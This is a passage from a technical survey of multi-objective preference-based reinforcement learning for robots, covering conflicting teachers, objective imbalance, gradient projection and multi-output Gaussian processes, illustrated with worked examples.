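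*PrefMoE* handles conflicting answers with several reward models and a rule that weights them for each trajectory. It predicted preferences more reliably than single models in simulated running and manipulation tasks. But the weights depend on the trajectory, not the person, so the method doesn't settle whose priorities the robot should follow.

### One judge for several experts

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method that learns from conflicting experts separately, then lets one person decide between them. The robot first learns a reward function from each expert's demonstrations. It then asks that person to compare trajectories and uses the answers to update a probability distribution over the weights on those rewards. The update works as in the cup example, but with a continuous range of weights. Between questions, the robot trains a single policy using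 the average weights under the current distribution.

Large rewards can make these updates too drastic. If the scores of A and C were ten times as large, a single answer would practically rule out the weight of 0.75. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide each expert's reward by the total reward of a policy that imitates that expert.

They tested the method in small grid worlds, using programs in place of the experts and the judge. In one world, a robot could rescue up to six lost people or spend its time fighting a fire. The judge always preferred the trajectory with more rescues and used the time spent on the fire only to break ties. After 10 questions, the robot rescued everyone but gave up time on the fire. It needed 25 questions to match the judge's preferences closely.

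The method takes less computing because it trains one policy instead of a set. But its distribution represents uncertainty about one judge's priorities. If several judges with opposite priorities answered the questions, the distribution could settle on a middle weight, as it does with the pooled answers about the cup.

### A set of policies to choose from

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains six policies instead of settling on one compromise. It fits a separate reward model to each teacher's comparisons, and each policy uses a different set of weights for the teachers. All six policies learn from a shared store of experience, and after each round of questions the method recalculates the stored rewards with the latest reward models. At the end, each person picks the policy they like best.

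Separate reward models are also useful when teachers have different expertise. Adikari and colleagues point out that most operators can tell whether a robot placed an object correctly, but it may take an expert to judge how stable its grip was. If everyone's answers are pooled, the other operators' answers could outweigh the expert's.

The main tests used programs as teachers, two with conflicting preferences on each of four simulated tasks. When a robot arm had to close a drawer, one teacher rewarded progress and the other rewarded smooth movement with little effort. LEMUR came closest to the results of a version that received the teachers' true rewards. Two alternatives made almost no progress: a single policy trained on the teachers' pooled answers and a single policy trained on the average of the two learned rewards.

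The scoring gave LEMUR an advantage over those two methods. Each teacher's result came from whichever policy suited that teacher best, so LEMUR had six chances, while a single-policy method had one. The comparison with PbMORL is fairer because it also trained six policies, using one reward model for all the teachers' answers. On a one-legged hopping robot, LEMUR's hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies scores well across many different trade-offs, was 3.67 million, compared with 2.27 million for PbMORL. On the other three tasks, the two methods' results were within one standard deviation of each other.

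MORAL improved at first on the hopping robot, then got worse. Adikari and colleagues attribute the decline to its fixed reward functions, which became unreliable once the policy behaved differently from the demonstrations. LEMUR keeps collecting comparisons and updating its reward models as the policies change.

The researchers also tried LEMUR with two human teachers, but they filled both roles themselves. One followed written instructions to prefer fast running, and the other followed instructions to prefer calm movement with little effort. Each answered 200 questions about short videos of a simulated running robot, over eight sessions that took less than 30 minutes in total. The robot took long, bounding strides when trained only on the first teacher's answers, and crouched low and covered less ground when trained only on the second's. LEMUR used both teachers' answers to produce a policy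 that the researchers describe as balancing the two styles.

The test shows the method can work with a realistic amount of human feedback. In the main tests, the programs usually answered 3,900 questions each, though 260 were enough for adequate policies. But the researchers judged the gaits by eye. Also, teachers who know the algorithm and follow opposite instructions probably give cleaner answers than two ordinary owners would.

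A set of policies works well when people use the robot at different times, since each person can choose the policy they prefer. If two people are waiting for the same cup, someone still has to choose one policy for both.

### A few representative rewards

A company with thousands of customers can't ask each of them hundreds of questions, and it may have to check every policy before release. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of medical leg exoskeletons, which need software validation and clinical evaluation in the United States. Their method, PREC, sorts people into groups with similar preferences and trains one reward model and one policy for each group. The company chooses the number of groups.

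In PREC, each person labels a small set of trajectories as good or bad. PREC first uses everyone's trajectories, without the labels, to train a network that predicts how the robot's state will change. This gives all the reward models a shared description of the robot's behaviour. It then alternates between assigning people to groups and refitting each group's reward model.

For the cup, suppose the "careful" group's model gives A a 90% chance of a "good" label and C a 20% chance, while the "quick" group's model gives them 20% and 90%. A new person calls A good and C bad. The probability of both labels is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the careful model and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 under the quick one. If the groups were equally likely beforehand, the person has a 97% chance of belonging to the careful group, so the method assigns them to it. Their labels count fully towards that group's model and slightly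 towards the other's, which keeps a small group's model from being influenced too much by a few unusual labels.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 programmed users. One measure of how well the users were grouped is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when users are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had access to the features behind the users' preferences. With two groups, the scores were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.62.

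The researchers then used three measures of how well the policies served everyone. Suppose seven people value only carefulness and three value only quickness. Each person's satisfaction with a motion is then its score on the objective that person values.

| Policy for the ten people | Mean | Mean of the worst-off three | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| E for everyone | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
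| A for seven, C for three | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the robot can have only one policy, A scores best on the mean and the compromise E scores best on the other two measures. Grouping removes this conflict when each person can have their group's policy. With three or five groups, PREC did better on all three measures and all four robots than methods that trained one shared policy or modelled each user separately. These advantages mostly remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Each user gave only 50 or 100 labels, too few to learn individual preferences reliably, so individual models might do better with many more labels per person.

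*Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, 2026) describes a method for training a single policy to treat objectives fairly. The method learns a reward for each objective, then maximises a welfare function that balances total performance against equal treatment of the objectives. When Adikari and colleagues adapted this method to their conflicting teachers, it earned reasonable rewards on the drawer task but failed to close the drawer, and it made no progress on the other three tasks.

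Welfare measures are harder to apply to human ratings because they assume that one person's 4 means the same as another's. Kim and colleagues' programmed users all scored behaviour on a common scale from 0 to 1, but a person who gives everything a 2 would always seem to be among the worst off. A robot that tried to help the worst off could then serve the strictest rater instead of the least satisfied one.

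## Why a robot learns some objectives well and neglects others

A robot may hurry and spill things even when its owner gives speed and care equal weight. The reward model may never have learned what careful carrying looks like, or it may score care correctly while training improves only the policy's speed. Both are forms of imbalanced learning, but they need different fixes.

### How imbalance starts

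The simplest cause is a difference in scale. Suppose one neural network predicts a person's ratings of care and quickness, and training minimises the sum of its squared errors. The person rates care from 1 to 5 but quickness from 10 to 50. An error of a tenth of the range is 0.4 points for care and 4 points for quickness, so the squared errors are 0.16 and 16. Removing the error in quickness lowers the loss 100 times as much, so training will mostly adjust the network to predict quickness. There is a similar effect when the scales match but the ratings of one objective vary more, because most of the error that training can remove is in that objective.

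One objective may also have fewer ratings than another. If a clock times 1,000 motions and a person rates 50 of them for care, quickness contributes 20 times as many terms to the loss. Averaging the loss within each objective corrects this, but the robot still has only 50 ratings from which to learn care. Noise makes the shortage worse, because the average of *n* ratings has an uncertainty of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. An objective with twice as much noise therefore needs four times as many ratings for the same precision.

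Good examples of one objective can be rare even when people rate every motion on both objectives. Suppose 95 of 100 motions get a 1 for care and five get a 5. A model that predicts 1.2 for every motion is off by only 0.2 on the 95, but it underrates each careful motion by 3.8. A policy trained on this model gets no extra reward for being careful, so it produces few careful motions for people to rate in the next round. Wu, White and colleagues describe a similar problem at the start of training, when a random policy produces mostly poor clips. Low ratings then dominate the data, which can make the updates unstable or biased. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* gives the example of an arm learning to organise a desk, where every demonstration includes reaching for an item but other subtasks are much rarer. Tasks with constraints, such as avoiding an obstacle on the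 way to a goal, can have the same problem.

The last cause is the policy's training. One network usually controls the whole motion, so an update that makes the arm faster may also make it rougher and undo earlier progress on care. This can happen even with a perfect reward model.

### Finding the fault

To check the reward model, a designer can hold back some ratings and measure how well the model predicts them on each objective. A small average error can be misleading. With 95 ones and five fives, a model that always predicts 1.2 is off by only 0.38 points on average. A better measure is the share of the variance in the ratings that the model explains:

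explained share = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the ratings)

Here both the mean squared error and the variance are 0.76, so the model explains none of the variation in the care ratings. Measuring the error separately for each rating would also reveal the problem. If the person rates some motions twice and the two scores differ by about as much as the model's error, noise in the ratings is probably the limit, and a better model would not help much.

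People can check the policy by rating new motions from the trained robot. If they rate the motions 2 for care on average but the reward model predicted 4.5, the fault is in the reward model, and the policy has learned motions that it overrates. If the model also predicted 2, its scores are right, and the policy may have failed to optimize for care. But the low score may also reflect a trade-off, if the owner's weights make the extra quickness worth the loss of care. Finding another policy that is more careful and no slower would rule out that explanation.

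A policy that takes the weights as an input allows a more direct test. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to walk with adjustable weights on five objectives, such as energy use, foot clearance and smoothness. They raised one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in equal steps and measured the average slope of the score for that objective. Because the steps are equal, this slope is the total change in the score divided by 0.9, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.65 would give a slope of 0.5. A slope near zero suggests neglect, unless the score was already high at every weight.

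In one version, the slope was 0.575 for foot clearance but only 0.009 for smoothness. When the researchers compared pairs of weights on smoothness, the higher weight produced the smoother walk in 53% of cases, barely better than chance. The average slope over the five objectives was 0.232, which would have hidden the near-zero slope for smoothness.

### When one update undoes another

A policy network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient of an objective points in the direction to change the parameters that improves the objective fastest. For example, a policy with two parameters might have the gradients g₁ = (4, 0) for quickness and g₂ = (−1, 1) for care. A small step in direction *d* changes objective *i* by about the step size times the dot product d·gᵢ.

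Adding the gradients gives the step (3, 1). Its dot product with g₁ is 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12, and its dot product with g₂ is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2. The step improves quickness but worsens care because the gradient for quickness is much longer.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced a remedy called PCGrad. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, and here it is −4. PCGrad then projects each gradient, which means removing the part that points against the other:

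g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (4, 0) + 2(−1, 1) = (2, 2)
g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−1, 1) + ¼(4, 0) = (0, 1)

The sum is (2, 3), which improves both objectives. A designer can also project only the gradient of the lower-priority objective.

| Method | Step | Effect on quickness | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (3, 1) | +12 | −2 |
| Project both | (2, 3) | +8 | +1 |
| Quickness first, project care | (4, 1) | +16 | −3 |
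| Care first, project quickness | (1, 3) | +4 | +2 |

Prioritizing quickness harms care more than simply adding the two updates does, because the projection stops the update for care from slowing the arm, but the update for quickness can still make the arm careless. Prioritizing care improves both objectives, though quickness improves much less.

Conflict alone doesn't mean that a step is wrong. The simple sum raises the total of the two scores by 12 − 2 = 10, while projecting both gradients raises it by 9. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict is harmful when one gradient is also much longer and the objectives are sharply curved. Over a full step, the dot products then overstate the gain on the dominant objective and understate the loss on the other. For two objectives, they prove that projection gives at least as good a total as simple addition if the curvature and the step size are large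 enough and the cosine of the angle between the gradients is at most −Φ, where

Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

Φ is 1 when the gradients are equally long and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. In the cup example, the cosine is −0.71 and Φ is 0.63, so the gradients meet this condition.

Projection can also stop training too early. If the gradients were (4, 0) and (−1, 0), projection would reduce both to (0, 0), even though a step along (3, 0) would raise the total. Yu and colleagues expect this to be rare, because gradients estimated from samples are noisy and seldom point in exactly opposite directions.

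With three or more objectives, one projection can undo another. Suppose the owner also wants a quiet arm, with gradient g₃ = (−1, −1). Projecting the gradient for care off the one for quickness gives (0, 1), as before. Projecting (0, 1) off g₃ then gives (−0.5, 0.5). This has a dot product of −2 with g₁, so it conflicts with quickness again. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes a case in which the final averaged step still harms one objective. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad works well in practice only if it projects in random order, and suggests that removing the conflicting part may therefore not always be right.

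Gradient conflicts can also help diagnose why a robot neglects an objective. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) tracks the share of sampled gradient pairs that conflict and uses it to adjust the scalarisation during training. A high share is evidence of interference in the policy, but it doesn't show whether the reward model is accurate.

### Automatic balancing and lost priorities

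Standardising subtracts an objective's average score from each of its scores and divides the result by their standard deviation. This corrects for one objective being rated from 1 to 5 and another from 10 to 50, but it adds no information about an objective with few or noisy ratings. It can also amplify noise. If all the motions were about equally careful and the person wavered between 3 and 4 when rating their care, dividing by the small standard deviation would make this wavering count as much as real differences in quickness.

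Standardising can also erase a priority. Suppose the owner wants care to count four times as much, and the designer multiplies the rewards for care by 4 before standardising them. Their standard deviation also becomes four times as large, so dividing by it cancels the weight. The designer has to apply the weights after standardising.

Another method sets the weights on the losses automatically. Kendall and colleagues proposed it for image tasks in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017), and Wu, White and colleagues later used it to combine two losses on a single rating. In a reward model that predicts quickness and care, the total loss would include L_c/(2σ_c²) + log σ_c for care, where L_c is the loss on care, and a matching term for quickness. As with single ratings, the model learns each σ during training, and σ² settles at the value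 of that objective's loss. This corrects for differences in scale, because an objective with larger numbers has a larger loss and gets a smaller weight. Noisy data also get less weight, which *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) describes as an advantage.

But this weighting can be a disadvantage for an objective the model hasn't learned yet. Kendall and colleagues intended σ to represent noise that more data would not remove. In practice, σ responds to all the remaining error. If the model predicts care poorly because it has seen few careful motions, the method lowers the weight on care, which may make care even slower to learn.

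The method can also exactly cancel a priority set by the designer. Suppose the designer multiplies the loss for care by *p* = 4 to make the model predict care more accurately. The care part of the formula becomes pL_c/(2σ_c²) + log σ_c, which is smallest when σ_c² = pL_c. The weight on L_c is then p/(2pL_c) = 1/(2L_c), the same as without *p*. To keep the priority, the designer has to multiply the log term by *p* as well, which makes the weight p/(2L_c).

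Even then, *p* only affects how accurately the model predicts care. The owner's preference between quickness and care is applied later, when a scalarisation combines the predictions into one reward. A designer can therefore balance the losses automatically and still set the scalarisation weights by hand.

None of these methods can supply missing examples of careful motions. The designer can collect more examples or use a multi-output Gaussian process, which uses ratings of one objective to help predict another.

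### Projection with priorities

In September 2025, Munn, Tidd and colleagues added priorities to gradient projection in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*. Their method, GCR-PPO, modifies the standard algorithm PPO. Ordinary PPO adds up all the rewards and trains one critic, a network that predicts the total future reward. GCR-PPO uses a multi-head critic, which makes a separate prediction for each reward. It updates the policy as follows:

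1. For each reward, calculate the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted.
2. Subtract each reward's average advantage, then divide all the advantages by one common number so that their sum has a standard deviation of 1.
3. Calculate a separate gradient for each reward.
4. Project the gradients that conflict, and add up the results.

Dividing the advantages for all objectives by the same number preserves their relative sizes. If the advantages for care and quickness are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 4 and 1, their sum has a standard deviation of √17, or about 4.1. Dividing by this gives standard deviations of 0.97 and 0.24, still in a ratio of 4 to 1. Standardising each objective separately would make both standard deviations equal to 1.

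The designer labels each reward as either a task objective, such as reaching a target, or a regulariser, such as a penalty for using too much torque. When a task objective conflicts with a regulariser, GCR-PPO projects only the regulariser. When two rewards of the same kind conflict, it projects both. The labels can therefore override what the owner wants. If a designer coded care as a penalty on jerky movement and labelled it a regulariser, the method would take the step (4, 1) in the cup example, which makes the arm less careful.

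Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with PPO on 13 simulated tasks from the IsaacLab suite, training each method ten times per task. GCR-PPO had the higher average reward on ten tasks. Four of these gains were statistically significant, as was one of the three losses. The average improvement, measured as the difference divided by the mean of the two rewards, was 4.6%, and most of it came from two tasks. The reward rose from 277 to 330 for a humanoid and from 23 to 33 for a walking robot that also had to move its arms to targets. The average gain on the other 11 tasks was below 1%. Gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicting pairs of gradients (rank correlation 0.74).

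The researchers also added up to four objectives to a running task and up to six to a throwing task. The robot received a fixed bonus whenever a measure such as its stride length or hip height was within a chosen range. The average gain was 79.7% for running but only 2.6% for throwing. PPO often learned to run without achieving the requested style, while GCR-PPO found a fast gait with long strides and low hips.

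Versions of the method without projection or without priorities were tested to find out which parts mattered. The table shows the average change compared with PPO.

| Version | IsaacLab tasks | Running and throwing | All 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head critic only | +2.1% | −12.0% | +0.2% |
| Projection without priorities | +4.8% | −17.3% | +1.9% |
| Projection with priorities | +4.6% | +41.2% | +9.5% |

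Priorities made almost no difference on the IsaacLab tasks, which engineers had already tuned extensively for PPO. On the less carefully tuned tasks, projection without priorities raised the running reward by 30.5% but lowered the throwing reward by 65.0%. The evidence for priorities is therefore strong for those two tasks, but not for robot learning in general. GCR-PPO also increased training time by up to 54% and made results vary more between runs.

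Huang and colleagues tested projection without priorities on their walking humanoid. One version combined the rewards before training a single critic. The others kept a separate critic for each objective and combined the advantages, the losses or the projected gradients. The table shows averages over three training runs. Hypervolume measures the range of good trade-offs the policy can produce.

| What the method combines | Slope for own objective | Average slope for others | Walking reward | Hypervolume |
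|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.761 | 0.316 |
| Advantages | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.409 | 0.109 |
| Losses | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.414 | 0.103 |
| Projected gradients | 0.233 | 0.114 | 0.393 | 0.104 |

Keeping the objectives separate for longer reduced the unwanted effects on other objectives, but the robot also responded less to the weights and walked worse. The last two methods differ only in the projection, and their results are almost identical, so the projection seems to have contributed little.

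The loss of range may be specific to this simulation. In a second simulation, combining the advantages gave a larger hypervolume than combining the rewards (0.298 compared with 0.238) and almost the same walking reward. The experiments don't isolate the reason for the difference.

### Keeping the objectives apart

A designer can also reduce interference by limiting which parameters each objective changes. Ewerton, Rother and colleagues (2018) did this in *Assisting Movement Training and Execution With Visual and Haptic Feedback* with relevance-weighted policy optimisation, an early method that learns objectives one after another. The task was to move a small cube through a window in a virtual wall. The three objectives were to begin near the starting point, pass close to the centre of the window and finish near the end point.

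The method first learns how relevant each parameter is to each objective, on a scale from 0 to 1. It varies the parameters, measures the resulting standard deviation of each objective's score, and favours relevance values with a high

R = exp(β(σ_o − Σσᵢ))

Here σ_o is the standard deviation for the chosen objective, the sum covers the other objectives, and β is a constant. With β = 1, standard deviations of 3 for the window and 1 for each of the other two objectives give R = e¹ = 2.7. If all three were 2, R would be e⁻² = 0.14. The method therefore searches for parameters that affect one objective but not the others.

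It then improves the objectives in turn, trying a wide range of values for the relevant parameters and keeping the rest close to their current averages. After each round, it updates the variance of parameter *n*:

new variance = (1 − f(n)) × old variance + f(n) × variance estimated from the best trials

The relevance f(n) is 1 for a parameter that fully affects the objective and 0 for one that doesn't affect it. An irrelevant parameter keeps its old variance, so the method can still explore that parameter when it moves on to another objective.

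Five people steered the cube with a device that could push back on their hands. Each made ten attempts without help, and the method used these to work out better movements. In ten more attempts, the device guided them towards those movements. All five passed closer to the centre of the window with guidance, a statistically significant improvement. The distances to the start and end points did not change significantly. The result for the starting point is unsurprising because the guidance began only when the person was about to move.

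The method suits this task because the early parameters mostly affect the start of the movement and the late ones mostly affect its end. It would probably help less with quickness and care, since the arm's speed affects both throughout the movement.

Using several policies avoids having to share one set of parameters. In October 2026, Zhang and Xiong proposed a measure of when this should help, called the objective conflict coefficient. It compares how often different policies visit each combination of state and action:

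Γ = max over policies *k* of Σₓ (d_k(x) − d̄(x))² / d̄(x)

Here d_k(x) is the share of policy *k*'s visits that go to combination *x*, and d̄(x) is the average of that share over all policies. The full definition also takes the largest value over all time steps. Suppose a careful policy moves slowly 75% of the time and fast 25% of the time, while a quick policy does the reverse. The average is 50% for each speed, so Γ = 0.25²/0.5 + 0.25²/0.5 = 0.25. Γ would be 0 if the policies behaved identically, and 1, the maximum for two policies, if one always moved slowly and the other always moved fast.

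Zhang and Xiong prove an upper limit on regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policies. The limit is proportional to √(1 + Γ), where Γ depends on how much the policies overlap. It is about 41% higher for two policies with no overlap than for two identical ones. The proof assumes that mixtures of a few basic policies can reproduce the best behaviour for every set of weights.

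Their practical method, the routed ensemble, trains a small set of policies. It estimates how well each policy would score on each trajectory under the current weights, assigns the trajectory to the policy with the highest score, and trains each policy only on the trajectories assigned to it. For the cup, one policy could learn mostly from slow motions and another from fast ones.

In a simple test, the researchers moved two goals further apart. As Γ rose from 0 to 0.74 and then to 1.00, the routed ensemble reduced regret by 0, 5.8 and 36.0. The benefit grew sharply between the last two settings, although Γ changed little. Γ cannot exceed 1 for two policies, so it is a poor measure of how far apart the goals are once the policies barely overlap.

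The researchers then tested the three-policy ensemble on simulated robots. On a benchmark of ten separate tasks, its success rate was 85.6%, compared with 82.0% for the best alternative and 81.3% when the trajectories were assigned at random. On three other robots, each with competing objectives within one task, the ensemble's hypervolume was 5.2, 18.3 and 20.3 million, compared with 4.9, 16.1 and 18.3 million for the method it built on. Random assignment gave 3.2, 15.6 and 18.1 million, so having several policies does not by itself explain the gains. The proved limit on regret doesn't apply directly to the routed ensemble, so these tests are better evidence that it works.

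In another test, one of two rewards was corrupted, and the ensemble still achieved nearly the best possible result on the other. But the target weights gave the corrupted reward no weight, which isn't a solution when the faulty reward is for care and the owner wants the robot to be careful.

### When the rewards come from people

Engineers coded the rewards in all these robot experiments. A coded reward gives a consistent score for every objective at every step, while a reward model fitted to human ratings makes errors that the balancing methods can't detect. If the model wrongly penalises every fast motion as careless, the gradients for quickness and care will conflict, and projection may sacrifice quickness because of that error. A halo effect, where people rate quick motions as more careful than they are, could hide a real conflict. The two gradients may then align while the robot spills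 more coffee.

Differences between raters are another source of error. The participants in the study by Kharyal and colleagues varied widely, but they gave only one overall rating per trajectory, so the study doesn't show what happens when people are consistent about quickness but inconsistent about care.

An experiment could test this by asking people to rate both objectives and then removing some of the ratings for care or adding noise to them. The owner's priorities would stay the same, so any extra neglect of care would come from the learning. Merker and colleagues' simulations with neglected objectives had a similar design but used demonstrations instead of ratings.

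## Modelling all the ratings together with a multi-output Gaussian process

Suppose we have timed 1,000 motions of the robot arm and a person has rated 50 of them for care. If quick motions tend to be careless, the timings also contain some information about care. A multi-output Gaussian process can use this information because it models quickness and care as two related functions of the motion.

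### Gaussian process regression for one objective

With a single objective, such as quickness, each motion *x* has an unknown value f(x). The values here are in standard deviations from the average, so an average motion has a value of 0. A Gaussian process assumes that the values of any set of motions follow a joint normal distribution. Before any ratings come in, every motion has a mean of 0, and a function called the kernel gives the covariance between the values of two motions. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

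k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

Here s² is the variance of the values, and the length-scale ℓ sets how different two motions can be before their values are nearly unrelated. *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (2026) uses this kernel with a separate length-scale for each input, so an input that hardly affects the values can have a very large length-scale.

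The model treats each rating as the motion's value plus normal noise with variance σ². If a person has rated the motions X and given them the ratings **y**, the prediction for a new motion *x* has the mean and variance

μ(x) = k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹**y**
v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x)

K is the matrix of covariances between the rated motions, k(x, X) is the row of covariances between the new motion and the rated ones, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the ratings. The variance falls from its prior value as people rate similar motions. For a given kernel and noise level, it depends on which motions they rated but not on the scores they gave.

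For example, suppose the motions differ only in how high the arm lifts the cup, and a person has given one motion a quickness score of 1. Let s² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and ℓ = 10 cm.

| Difference in height from the rated motion | Kernel | Predicted quickness | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 cm | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 20 cm | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 30 cm | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

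The model predicts 0.8 for the rated motion itself because part of the score may be noise. A motion 30 cm higher or lower is too different for the rating to help predict its score.

### Adding a second objective

A designer who fits one Gaussian process to quickness and another to care gets no information about care from a quickness score. A multi-output Gaussian process adds a covariance between the objectives:

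cov(f_i(x), f_j(x′)) = B_ij k(x, x′)

B is the coregionalisation matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the objectives, and its other entries are the covariances between them. The formulas for the mean and variance stay the same, except that K now covers every pair of ratings, including pairs for different objectives.

Suppose both objectives have a variance of 1 and their correlation ρ is −0.8. A motion gets a quickness score of 1, with a noise variance of 0.25, and no rating for care. The prediction for its care is

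mean = −0.8 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = −0.64
variance = 1 − (−0.8)² / (1 + 0.25) = 0.488

Separate models would have left the prediction for care at 0 with a variance of 1. The reduction in variance depends on ρ², so a negative correlation between objectives is as informative as a positive one of the same size.

A second quickness score for the same motion lowers the variance for care to 0.43, and no number of further scores can lower it below 1 − ρ² = 0.36. Chai (2010), in *Multi-task Learning with Gaussian Processes*, proved the same limit for the average error over all inputs. A single rating of care would lower the variance to 0.20, so the robot still needs some ratings of care, however many quickness scores it has.

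B also must not give any weighted sum of the objectives a negative variance. When there are more than two objectives, this means they can't all conflict strongly with one another. For example, if quickness has a correlation of −0.8 with both care and quietness, then care and quietness must have a correlation of at least 0.28 with each other.

In practice, the designer estimates B, the length-scale and the noise from the ratings. The usual method picks the values that maximise the log of the marginal likelihood, the probability of all the ratings under the model:

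log p(**y**) = −½**y**ᵀC⁻¹**y** − ½ log|C| − (N/2) log 2π

N is the number of ratings and C is their covariance matrix, including the noise. The first term improves when the model fits the ratings. The second penalises a model flexible enough to fit almost any ratings.

### When the joint model gains nothing

A joint model can make exactly the same predictions as separate ones. Suppose people have rated every motion on every objective without any noise. The covariance matrix of the ratings is then B ⊗ K, where K holds the kernel values for the motions alone. The symbol ⊗ (the Kronecker product) means replacing each entry B_ij with the whole block B_ij K. If **k** is the row of kernel values between a new motion and the rated ones, the predicted means for all the objectives are

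(B ⊗ **k**)(B ⊗ K)⁻¹**y** = (BB⁻¹ ⊗ **k**K⁻¹)**y** = (I ⊗ **k**K⁻¹)**y**

B cancels out, so the prediction for care uses only the ratings for care, and its weights and variance are the same as in a separate model. Geostatisticians, who predict quantities such as metal concentrations at unsampled places, knew this result before machine learning researchers did, and Chai pointed out what it implies for learning several tasks together.

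When two motions are similar, a quickness score for the first can help predict the care of the second only by improving the estimate of the first motion's care. If the person has already rated the first motion's care exactly, the quickness score doesn't improve the prediction.

The cancellation fails when ratings are noisy or missing. With ρ = −0.8, the variance of the prediction for the care of a motion depends on the motion's ratings as follows.

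| Ratings of the motion | No noise | Noise variance 0.25 | Noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quickness only | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Care only | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Human ratings always contain some noise, so the joint model nearly always improves the estimates at least slightly. At the moderate noise level, adding the quickness score lowers the variance of the care estimate from 1 to 0.49 when the care rating is missing, but only from 0.20 to 0.17 when the person has already rated care.

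The gain can also go in one direction only. If a clock times every motion exactly and a person rates some of them for care, the ratings for care can't improve the predictions of quickness, but the times can still help to predict care. Chai derived a simple formula for one such case, in which earlier motions have exact scores on both objectives and the new motion has an exact score for quickness:

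predicted care = ĉ + ρ(q − q̂)

Here *q* is the measured quickness, and ĉ and q̂ are the predictions of separate models for care and quickness. For example, the separate models might predict 0.3 for care and 0.2 for quickness, while the measured quickness is 1.2. Quickness is 1 higher than predicted, so the prediction for care drops by 0.8 to −0.5. The variance of this new prediction is 0.36 times that of the separate model's prediction.

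The exact cancellation also assumes that the joint and separate models use the same length-scale. Fitting one length-scale to all the ratings can help an objective that has few of its own, but it can also do harm. With 1,000 times for quickness and 50 ratings for care, the length-scale will mostly reflect quickness. If a small change in the path can make the cup hit the edge of a shelf, care varies more abruptly than quickness, and the model will smooth out those abrupt changes.

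### Giving each objective its own pattern

The linear model of coregionalisation removes the restriction to one kernel. It builds each objective from several independent hidden functions u_r, each with its own kernel k_r:

f_i(x) = Σ_r a_ir u_r(x)
cov(f_i(x), f_j(x′)) = Σ_r a_ir a_jr k_r(x, x′)

Each hidden function contributes its own coregionalisation matrix, with entries a_ir a_jr. The previous model is the special case where all the kernels are the same.

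For the cup, u₁ could be the arm's general pace and u₂ the steadiness of its wrist, with

quickness = u₁
care = −0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂

Each objective still has a variance of 1, and the two still have a correlation of −0.8 for any one motion. But pace might vary gradually from motion to motion, while steadiness changes with small details of the path. Suppose a rated motion and a new one have a kernel value of 0.9 for pace and 0.1 for steadiness. The rated motion has exact scores of 1 for quickness and −0.2 for care, so u₁ and u₂ are both 1.

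The joint model predicts −0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = −0.66 for the new motion's care, with a variance of 0.48. A separate model uses only the care score, which is close to average, and predicts −0.12 with a variance of 0.63. The joint model does better even though the ratings are complete and exact, because the quickness score shows how much of the care score came from pace, and that part carries over to the new motion. The prediction for quickness doesn't improve, since quickness depends on pace alone.

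This flexibility requires more ratings. A single coregionalisation matrix has 3 separate entries for two objectives and 55 for ten, and the linear model can have several such matrices. Designers often limit the number of hidden functions to reduce the number of entries to estimate.

### Times, ratings and spills in one model

The formulas so far treat every score as a number with normal noise. That suits a measured time, but a rating from 1 to 5 is an ordered category, and a spill either happens or doesn't. *Heterogeneous Multi-output Gaussian Process Prediction* (Moreno-Muñoz, Álvarez and Artés-Rodríguez, 2018) links the hidden functions through a linear model of coregionalisation and gives each output its own likelihood. For the cup, a designer could use normal noise for the time, the ordinal threshold model for ratings of care and a yes-or-no likelihood for spills.

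Each rated objective would need its own thresholds. A rating of 5 for quickness sets no upper limit on the hidden value, so it supports only a rough prediction about care. Comparisons can also have their own likelihood. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) combines people's preferences with numerical measurements in this kind of model to tune controllers.

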